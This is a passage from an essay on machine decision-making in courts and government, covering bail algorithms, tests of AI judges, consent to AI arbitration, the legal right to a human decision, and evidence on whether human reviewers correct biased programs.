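In practice, courts usually give a judge the algorithm's score and let her override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied these overrides in a large city on the US east coast. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely because she was lenient. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% chose which cases to override no better than chance. On average, overrides raised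 the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer. They used information that the algorithm lacked, and in a survey they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release. There is therefore some support for the idea that a person can notice what a formula leaves out, but most judges in this city who tried to do so did worse than the algorithm. A court could let only its best judges override the score, but it would then have to tell a defendant that nobody could consider her unusual circumstances because her judge wasn't allowed to override it.

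*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results for machine decisions, from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a simple risk score, in some cases but not in others. The judge agreed with its recommendation slightly more often when shown it, but made about as many mistakes as without it. The results would have been worse if the score had replaced the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. They would also have been worse if a language model had replaced the judge.

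These findings are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a program far more elaborate than the Wisconsin score, and Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. In the Wisconsin cases where the judge did not see the score, the judge required cash bail for 25% of people, while the score recommended it for about 36%, so some of the score's mistakes may reflect a stricter policy rather than poorer prediction. Dyevre's review of the research concludes that comparisons between algorithms and humans give mixed results. It also reports that, given one defendant who will get into trouble and one who will not, existing pretrial scores typically rank the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even a formula that predicts better than the magistrate may therefore be wrong about many people.

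A score can also change decisions without giving the judge any new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, perhaps because judges risked less by making them. If judges detain harmless people because they fear bad press, this could be an improvement, though we might prefer judges who would release those people without a recommendation.

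### Volokh's test

Most legal decisions are harder to check than bail decisions, because no later event reveals whether a judge read a contract correctly, for example. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposes a blind test that assesses machine judges by the opinions they write. Ten average judges and a program would each write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would compare them without knowing which came from the program. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge. It would not need to match the country's best judge, because that judge cannot hear everybody's case.

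Volokh wants the panel to ask which opinions are most persuasive. A program that could write winning arguments for either side could also write the best argument for each possible result and then choose the strongest. If judges kept adopting its drafts, a court could promote it from drafter to decider, just as a law firm promotes a junior lawyer. He would use a different test for questions of fact than for questions of law. He also worries about hackers.

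A persuasive opinion can be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study, models predicted the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights and explained their reasoning. Human readers rated the reasoning almost equally comprehensive whether or not the model had predicted the court's decision correctly. Volokh could fairly reply that thorough reasoning is not always persuasive, and that the court might have been wrong. But an opinion can also persuade by leaving out an awkward fact, and the panel would notice this only if it read the whole case file.

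Experts do notice some kinds of bad reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave language models the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears appeals about public contracts. The models got 72% of the facts right, but less than 40% of their legal reasoning was accurate. The human examiners found serious errors beneath what they called "deceptive fluency". A language model that marked the same answers gave substantially different grades. These results count against the models of 2025 but support Volokh's test, provided humans sit on the panel.

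A more serious limitation is that prejudice may not be visible in any single opinion. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 15 models as judges and found significant unfairness in 14 of them. Their average inconsistency was over 15%, even at the setting that makes their output least random. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used 20 models as jurors and found that they stuck to first impressions and favoured people they had an affinity with. A panel that read ten well-argued opinions might not detect any of this. Human judges have similar faults. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compared models with earlier results for people. Prestige influenced the models less, but they were more inclined to see a victim as virtuous.

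Volokh's test has the merit of not assuming that human judges are good. Posner and Saran seem to assume this when they treat GPT-4o's resemblance to law students as a weakness. A panel that did not know who had written the opinions could at least say which it preferred.

### Absolute bars and outweighable wrongs

Even if a machine decides better, there can be two kinds of objection to using it. An *absolute bar* forbids using a machine for certain decisions whatever the benefits, much as international law forbids torture even in wartime. Heyns suggested that killing by machine might fall under such a bar, while Purves and colleagues thought it a pro tanto wrong, which sufficient benefits can outweigh. Artificial Lawyer's *Can or Should AI Judges Deliver Justice?* takes the stricter view of grave sentences. Although the site generally welcomes AI in legal work, it holds that a human must make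 any decision that could end someone's life as they know it. It regards a judge whose thinking AI has steered as no better than an AI judge.

Suppose magistrates wrongly jailed 150 people and a machine would wrongly jail only one of them. An absolute bar on machine decisions would still require the court to use magistrates. It would be strange to justify jailing the other 149 as a way of respecting them. The ban on torture is different because it protects people from something terrible, whereas many prisoners would gladly accept a machine's decision if it let them go home.

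Basing the ban on authority seems to rule out only machines that no parliament has authorised. A better, practical argument for a strict rule is that ministers who could use machines whenever the benefits seemed large would tend to exaggerate those benefits, as the Australian government did when it expected Robodebt to save billions. This justifies making the rule difficult to change, though good enough evidence could still justify changing it.

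### How large is the wrong?

If the wrong is pro tanto, we need some idea of its size. Here is an invented example. Of 1,000 detention decisions, magistrates get 150 wrong and a machine gets 100 wrong. To begin with, suppose that every mistake is a wrongful detention. Suppose also that the machine does a small wrong, *s*, to everyone it decides about, even when it is correct, and let *h* be the harm of a wrongful detention. The magistrates then cause a total of 150*h*, and the machine causes 100*h* + 1,000*s*. The magistrates are the better choice only if

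1,000*s* > 50*h*, or *s* > *h*/20.

So for the objection to prevail, the wrong to each person must exceed one twentieth of the harm of a wrong decision. If a wrongful detention lasts three weeks, that is about a day in a cell. Susienka might think that being judged by something that cannot recognise you as a person is worse than that. Many defendants would probably disagree, especially those who have been detained before. But if the machine avoided only five mistakes in a thousand, the threshold would fall to one two-hundredth, or about two and a half hours, and the objection would be much harder to dismiss.

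These numbers favor the magistrates by assuming that they wrong nobody when they decide correctly. If 200 of the 1,000 defendants would have had a magistrate who never read the file, only the other 800 lose anything by having a machine decide, and the wrong to each of them must exceed one sixteenth of *h*. The numbers may also favor the machine. Suppose the magistrates' 150 mistakes are 90 wrongful detentions and 60 wrongful releases, while the machine's 100 are 80 wrongful detentions and 20 wrongful releases. Most of the benefit then goes to people whom released defendants would have harmed. The defendants bear all of the small wrongs in return for only ten fewer wrongful detentions, so for them the threshold is one hundredth of *h*.

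### Many small wrongs against a few grave ones

Some philosophers think we should not add up a thousand small wrongs and compare the total with fifty grave ones, as this calculation does. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagined Jones, a worker trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought they should free him at once, however many people were watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

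Alastair Norcross has argued on the other side that we constantly accept grave harm to a few people for the sake of small benefits to many. A much lower speed limit would save lives, but most of us would rather get home sooner. Perhaps this shows only that we are careless about road deaths. Or perhaps we accept the current limit because each of us gains from it and runs a small risk, whereas Jones suffers all of the harm.

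If Scanlon is right, the objection to machine deciders is seriously weakened. No defendant who receives a correct decision from a machine suffers anything comparable to three weeks of wrongful detention, so these defendants' complaints cannot combine to outweigh those of people whom the machine would have spared. This is a problem for critics who appeal to the worth of each individual, because they tend to distrust adding up harms across people but may need to do so here. They can instead argue that the wrong to each person is grave in itself, but then they have to explain why so many people would accept it to avoid a few weeks in jail.

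We can compare human and machine decisions without adding anything up across people. Each defendant could ask, before her hearing, which she should want. If all the mistakes are wrongful detentions and she knows nothing special about her case, the machine reduces her risk of being wrongly detained from 15% to 10%, and she can decide whether that is worth losing a human decision. Most defendants might choose the machine.

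But some people do know something special about their cases. The mother with a hospital letter may be almost certain that a magistrate would release her and that the formula would not. If the formula makes fewer mistakes overall but makes most of them about people in unusual circumstances, she faces a greater risk of a mistake and also loses her human decision, even though the average defendant is better off. She has a stronger complaint than others, and a court could answer it by letting a magistrate hear cases like hers.

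### Agreeing to a machine arbitrator

Perhaps we can avoid some of this weighing by asking people what they want. Suppose two building firms disagree about an invoice. Both have lawyers and know how an AI arbitrator works, and they agree to use one because it is cheaper. If the losing firm's owner later complained that no human had considered her case, her opponent could reply that she had chosen this. She agreed to the procedure knowing she might lose, as people do when they toss a coin to decide who pays for dinner.

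Such arbitrators may soon be common. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, is working on one. According to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, it would make mistakes, as judges do, but would never have too many cases to handle in the time available.

A worker who signs a contract that sends every future dispute to her employer's AI arbitrator has also agreed, in a sense, but her agreement seems to count for much less morally than the builders' does. She may not have read the clause, does not yet know what the dispute will be about, and cannot bargain over it. If every employer in her town uses the same contract, she can refuse only by not working. American law may well treat her signature as enough to bind her, since the US Supreme Court held in 2018 that employers could enforce contracts that make workers arbitrate their claims one by one.

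Consent given out of need can still be valid. A man who will die without a dangerous operation can validly consent to it, and his surgeon would wrong him by refusing to operate on the ground that he had no real choice. But the surgeon did not make him ill. Suppose a court tells the arrested woman that a formula can decide her case now, or she can wait four days in a cell for a magistrate. She would be sensible to choose the formula, and we should not stop her. The court owed her a prompt hearing anyway, though, so it cannot use her choice to justify the delay that led to it. An agreement does little to answer an objection when one party obtained it by withholding something it owed the other.

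Consent can also affect people who did not give it. If two parents agree to let a program decide where their daughter will live, their agreement does not count as hers. Gandall and colleagues predict an "Arbitration State", in which private machine arbitration gradually outcompetes the public courts. If they are right, and governments let the courts decline because fewer people use them, a tenant who wants a human judge in 2040 may be unable to get one because other people agreed to machine arbitration.

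### Four decisions compared

The example suggests which features of a decision affect how easily the use of a machine can be justified. High *stakes* increase both the harm of a mistake and the importance of recognition. They do not by themselves show that a human should decide, but a court needs better evidence before it trusts a machine with such a decision. *Reversibility* matters because that evidence may be wrong, and it is safer to find this out from mistakes that someone can undo. *Discretion* makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake, and so to show that the machine makes fewer of them. *State coercion* means that the person cannot walk away, and it raises the question of authority. The *human alternative* determines how much the person loses when a machine decides, since a hurried official with many cases may offer neither accuracy nor recognition.

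| | Parking fine | Benefit claim | Dismissal | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Low | Often high | High | Very high |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | Yes, with a refund | Partly | Partly | No |
| Discretion | Little | Some | Often a lot | A lot |
| State coercion | Yes, but mild | No force, but claimants depend on the state | None directly | Yes |
| Human alternative | A warden's glance | Often slow and rushed | A manager who may have a grudge | A judge who hears both sides and gives reasons |

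A camera that fines drivers for overstaying in a parking space wrongs them only slightly, if at all, because a warden would have looked at the same clock and given them no more thought. This is so even though the state will force them to pay, which suggests that coercion alone is not a strong reason to insist on a human. If a driver overstayed because her car had broken down, the council can cancel the fine, and she loses no more than an afternoon.

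A disabled man who claims support has much more at stake, and he may wait eight months for an officer to read his form. A program that approved clear claims the same day would give people what the state owed them, and it is hard to see who could object. But if the program wrongly refuses his claim and he loses his flat, paying him later does not give him back his home. He may also have a condition that the program's designers never thought of. So it is easier to justify letting a program approve claims than letting it refuse them, though taxpayers could complain if it approved too many.

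Dismissals vary in how much judgment they need. If a firm has agreed with its staff to make the newest people redundant first, a program can sort them by starting date and anyone can check the list. Deciding whether a nurse neglected her patients by leaving the ward for ten minutes takes more judgment, because someone has to consider why she left and what else she could have done. If she has worked there for twenty years, an employer that lets a program dismiss her treats her as if those years had meant nothing, even if it says that a private business can decide as it likes. She might still prefer the program if the only alternative were a manager who had wanted to get rid of her for months.

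Prison sentences are the hardest case, partly because they are the gravest. Missed court dates show whether a bail prediction was right, but no later event shows whether a burglar deserved two years or three. Part of a sentence may depend on a prediction, but even a perfect prediction would not settle how much punishment someone deserves. A Wisconsin judge took a COMPAS rating of "high risk" into account when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years. Loomis objected that the score factored in his sex, and Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that the company behind COMPAS refused to reveal how. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had other grounds for it.

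The argument from accuracy is therefore weakest for sentencing, the decision people most want a human to make. Human decisions are also usually better in sentencing than in bail or benefits cases, since a judge may spend hours on a serious sentence and must explain it in open court. A defendant who pleads guilty and receives four years after a ten-minute hearing gets less of this care, so he loses less if a machine replaces the judge, but he also has a strong claim to a longer hearing.

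## The right to a human decision

Even if a court may sometimes let a machine decide, the person affected might be entitled to insist on a human. A *right to a human decision* is a claim to have a human make, review or be available to make a decision about oneself. According to the paper *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have all endorsed such a right, with little public attention. The paper distinguishes the rights to contest a machine's decision before a human, to opt out of machine decisions in advance, and to exclude machines from certain decisions.

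### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

If the arrested woman has a right to *contest* the formula's order, she can ask a magistrate to review her case. She can explain that her son was in hospital, and the magistrate can question her, give reasons and release her. This largely answers the complaint that nobody listened. But she spent her first night in a cell because of an order that no moral agent made, and a later appeal cannot change that. Purves and colleagues, who think that people should make grave decisions for the right reasons, would still object to the first order. A magistrate who decides the case afresh makes a human decision, but one who only checks the formula's arithmetic may have to ignore her son's hospital stay.

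A right to contest also helps only the people who use it. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that private insurers in the Medicare programme refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against fewer than 12% of these refusals, although about 82% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures cover refusals by staff as well as by programs. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but many of those who did not appeal would probably have won.

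A right to *opt out* would let the woman ask for a magistrate before any decision is made. This suits Susienka's objection, because people disagree about how much it matters that someone bears the moral weight of a decision, and each defendant could judge that for herself. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* adds that machine decisions may suggest to some people that machines rank above them. A person who can refuse a machine's judgment has less reason to think so.

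The right to choose a human decision over a formula is of little use to a defendant who has to wait four days in a cell for a magistrate. Courts might also start to suspect that people who avoid the formula have something to hide. In a dispute between two parties, one party's opt-out can harm the other. If a landlord can insist on a human judge, a tenant who wants her £600 deposit back this week may have to wait a year. The right to opt out also doesn't stop a minister from changing the formula overnight, and most defendants might still choose to be judged by it.

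A right to *exclude* machines would forbid the court to use the formula for detention even if the woman asked for it. Only this form of the right fully satisfies the arguments from role-reversible judgment and the non-delegable core, because they concern how citizens govern one another and not just what one defendant wants. But it is odd to call this the woman's right if she cannot give it up, and it is more like a duty the court owes to everyone.

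Excluding machines can also leave people with worse decisions. Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which used a highly effective program to find defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city returned to human judgment and found far fewer. People left with bad pipes had reason to regret the change, even though choosing where to dig is not a decision about a person.

The reason for the right affects how far it extends. The abstract of a talk on OxTalks discusses three possible grounds: dignity, the wish to be judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values. It warns that the right may give us "considerably more than we bargained for". For example, mandatory life sentences might also violate a right to be judged by someone who weighs moral reasons.

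### The law in late 2026

The rules below mix these forms, and they often give people a weaker right than their titles suggest.

| Rule | Form of the right | Main justification |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (European Union) | Exclusion, with exceptions that usually leave a right to contest | Protection against error, discrimination and other risks to people's rights |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (United Kingdom) | Contest, with a stricter rule for sensitive data | Easier use of automation, with safeguards for the people affected |
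| California's privacy regulations | Opt out, which a business can often replace with an appeal to a human | People's control over how businesses use their information |
| California's 2026 law on dismissal | Exclusion of AI as the sole decider | Human accountability for dismissals |
| Satterthwaite's report to the United Nations | Exclusion of machines as final deciders in court | The right to an independent and impartial tribunal |
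| UNESCO's guidelines for courts | Exclusion of machines as substitutes for judges | Human rights and the responsibility of judges |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, although the wording sounds like an opt-out and Huq read it as one in 2020. A German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA said that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score to the borrower, and the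 bank might not have known how to.

The ban exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So the rule often lets a machine decide and gives the person a right to appeal. The regulation does not cover criminal proceedings. A separate directive also bans fully automated decisions there, unless national law permits them and gives people a right to human intervention. The woman's right to a magistrate would therefore depend mostly on her country's law.

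In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had actually used their data, because people cannot contest a decision they do not understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. Claiming a trade secret does not automatically excuse the agency from explaining, since a court or regulator can examine the secret and decide how much the customer may see. Vredenburgh makes a similar argument, that people need explanations in order to stand up for themselves.

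In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments also seem to have been unconvinced, since their first compromise text dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed a common position on 21 October 2026, and a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), mentions no change to Article 22. The European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), so the original article remains in force but could still change.

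Britain has already moved from excluding machine-only decisions to letting people contest them. Since early 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided that they tell the people affected and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of employment law at Oxford, calls this the loss of the "general right to a human decision" in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*. This is accurate if the right means that a human decides first. A British worker dismissed by a program can still demand that a human look at the case, but only after losing the job.

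American rules vary by state and subject. In the *Loomis* case, Wisconsin's supreme court said that a risk score must not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Huq takes this to mean that a human judge must be involved. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans and housing, but a business can often avoid this by offering an appeal to someone who can overturn the result. The regulations therefore treat opting out and appealing as interchangeable, although only opting out gives people a human decision from the start.

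In September 2026 California also adopted a law against dismissing workers by AI alone. Its governor had vetoed an earlier version in 2025 because he thought it restricted employers too broadly. In June, aireplacedme's *You've Been Scored* described the new bill as requiring human oversight when AI assists in a dismissal and giving workers a right to appeal. A nurse with twenty years' experience would benefit from this oversight if her manager considered why she left the ward, but would gain very little if he only had to approve the program's recommendation.

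### A human judge

Satterthwaite holds courts to a stricter standard. International law guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and the UN Human Rights Committee regards this as an absolute right. Satterthwaite infers that a tribunal must give people access to a human judge. She applies this even to small claims, because the person suing may depend on the money.

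Her inference needs more support, because a formula that no minister could change might be more independent than many judges, and it has no stake in any case. The judges she consulted gave other reasons. Some said that family cases need human understanding, or that a defendant keeps her dignity only if a human decides whether she is guilty. Others said that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. Earlier sections discussed these objections, which would have to succeed on their own before anyone could read them into the word "tribunal".

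Satterthwaite also quotes a 2025 judgment of Pakistan's Supreme Court, which held that the legitimacy of justice stems from "the belief that a fellow human has truly listened". But people may believe this when it is false, and could go on believing it for years in a court where judges sign whatever a program drafts.

Her report also recommends that states never use predictive analytics as a basis for prosecution or detention. This goes well beyond a right to a human judge, because it would stop a magistrate from relying on a risk score even as advice. If such scores help courts release more people safely, following this recommendation would keep some defendants in jail.

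UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) treat AI as an aid that should not replace a judge's own reasoning. UNESCO's broader 2021 recommendation on AI ethics gives a reason for this, which is that AI can never take over ultimate human responsibility. This argument is about who is responsible for a decision, so it would allow a machine to do much of the work if a judge still took responsibility for the result.

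It is uncertain whether judges will do so. The EU's AI Act requires institutions that use high-risk systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) examines what would happen if courts gave judges this role. A judge would then be responsible for noticing when she relies too much on the program. Satterthwaite doubts that checking is a general solution. Judges cannot easily tell whether flawed data influenced a program, and if they repeat its work to make sure, it no longer saves them time.

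### Whether reviewers correct machines

In 2022 the American researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded from earlier experiments that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make faulty programs seem safe to use and shift the blame to the staff who operate them. He proposed that agencies be required to show in advance that a program is suitable and that its form of oversight works, and then to seek public approval.

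There is some evidence from real offices that officials defer to a program's decisions. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. This does not prove that they deferred, since the program might usually have been right. But they had little time to examine its results, and it is hard to believe that so crude a tool misjudged fewer than one person in a hundred.

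More recent experiments have tested what reviewers do when the program is definitely at fault. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI with a severe racial bias advised them, participants followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. That year the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made decisions about hiring or loans. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory program as a fair one.

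These reviewers had a difficult task, because a bias that affects which of two good candidates gets the job may not show in any one pair of files. Reviewers can do better when they have information the machine lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores calls about possible child neglect, and a technical fault once caused it to show staff the wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. The staff had other information about each case, including what the caller had said.

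The kind of human review matters more than whether there is one. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes between people who only monitor a system, those who take a single action at the end, and those who interact with it throughout. It argues that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should not make that person a scapegoat. The Social Science Research Council's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* asks whether workers have the training to interpret a system's results and the right to reject them.

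### The reviewer's dilemma

If a reviewer always agrees with the machine, she adds nothing to its accuracy. If she disagrees with it, she may replace correct decisions with wrong ones. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a machine gets 100 of 1,000 detention decisions wrong. A reviewer reverses *n* of them, and *q* is the share of her reversals that correct a mistake. The number of mistakes is then

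100 − *qn* + (1 − *q*)*n* = 100 + *n*(1 − 2*q*).

She reduces the number of mistakes only if *q* is more than one half. If she reversed 100 decisions at random, she would correct about 10 mistakes and make about 90 new ones, which would leave 180 in total. She therefore has to pick out files in which the machine is more likely to be wrong than right, although it is right nine times out of ten overall, and this becomes harder as the machine improves.

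In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that legislators insist most on a human in the loop where the stakes are highest, given the evidence that automation works well in many high-stakes fields. If a machine is better than the available humans, routine human approval may lead to avoidable deaths or loss of liberty.

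But the dilemma rests on the assumption that the reviewer has only the information the machine had. A mother who appeals because she has a letter from the hospital gives the magistrate new information. Mistakes may therefore be much more common among appealed decisions than among all decisions, which makes it easier for *q* to exceed one half. Some people with weak cases will appeal too, like Huq's Elizabeth Taylors, but the magistrate can turn them down. A right to contest therefore avoids the dilemma better than a rule that a human must sign every order, at least for people who manage to appeal.

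The dilemma also assumes that accuracy is the only purpose of review. A magistrate who reads the file, thinks about it and agrees with the formula's recommendation has not reduced the number of mistakes, but she has provided what Susienka asks for. However, her signature looks the same as that of a colleague who read nothing. A court could ask magistrates to record their own view before they see the recommendation. It could also plant a few obviously mistaken recommendations, as airports add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans to test their staff, as long as it kept these from affecting real defendants.

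### Alternatives to the right

Huq concludes that nothing justifies a general right to a human decision. He looks for a basis in the accuracy of decisions, the interests of the person affected, defects in how machines decide, and effects on society. He has some sympathy for the last. If a human must approve every drone strike, for example, an army may carry out fewer of them, and human decision-makers can leave room for the law to develop. But he thinks these are reasons to design institutions well, and that people pressing individual claims will do little to reduce the power of governments and large companies.

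Huq would instead bar machines from deciding when there is too little data, when nothing measurable corresponds to what we want to know, or when the decision involves a moral judgment. Where machines are suitable, he tentatively proposes a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision*. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, for example, 60% of the people given a 60% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq uses the term more broadly, for a tool that does not rely on flawed data, meets the usual standards of performance, and respects due process, privacy and equality.

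This right would have helped the victims of Robodebt more than a hurried human reviewer, because the averaging method would have failed any such test. But Huq's restriction on moral judgments may exclude machines from more decisions than he expects. He thinks machines could be suitable for bail decisions because these depend on a prediction, but someone must also decide how great a risk justifies locking a person up and whether an unusual reason for missing court should count. If these are moral judgments, his principle requires a human to make them, at least when the rules are written. If the rules cannot settle such questions in advance, it may also require a human to decide the particular case, which could amount to a limited right to a human decision.

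Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is harsher about the existing European right. He considers several purposes for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". The evidence on reviewers supports his conclusion about accuracy when they merely approve a machine's recommendations. It is less clear that the right has failed to protect dignity, since reviewers who really consider a case may show the respect that Susienka wants even if they correct few mistakes. Huq noted in 2020 that the right had had little practical effect for most of its history, so we know less about how it would work if regulators enforced it, although a right this hard to enforce may have failed anyway.

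Adams-Prassl wants the law to protect human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop as well as in it. Before an employer introduces a program, for instance, its staff could help decide whether to use it and what it may measure. After a decision, a worker could challenge it, and a regulator could watch for patterns across thousands of cases. This fits Huq's observation that people always have some part in a machine's decisions because they design it, so the real dispute is about when they should be involved.

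These measures can be combined with the right to a human decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which adopts several ideas from Adams-Prassl's research team, gives people who find work through apps information about the programs that manage them. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and uses other protections for the remaining decisions. A driver who loses his account loses his income that day, so an appeal three weeks later might come too late to pay his rent.

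The arrested woman could have similar protection. Parliament could set the formula's points in public, an auditor could test it, and a magistrate could rehear her case the next morning. If the formula could only release people, and had to send everyone else to a magistrate straight away, no machine would order her detention. Defendants with low scores would go home within minutes, and the magistrate would have more time for the rest. But the magistrate would know that the formula had not released the woman, and might defer to it.
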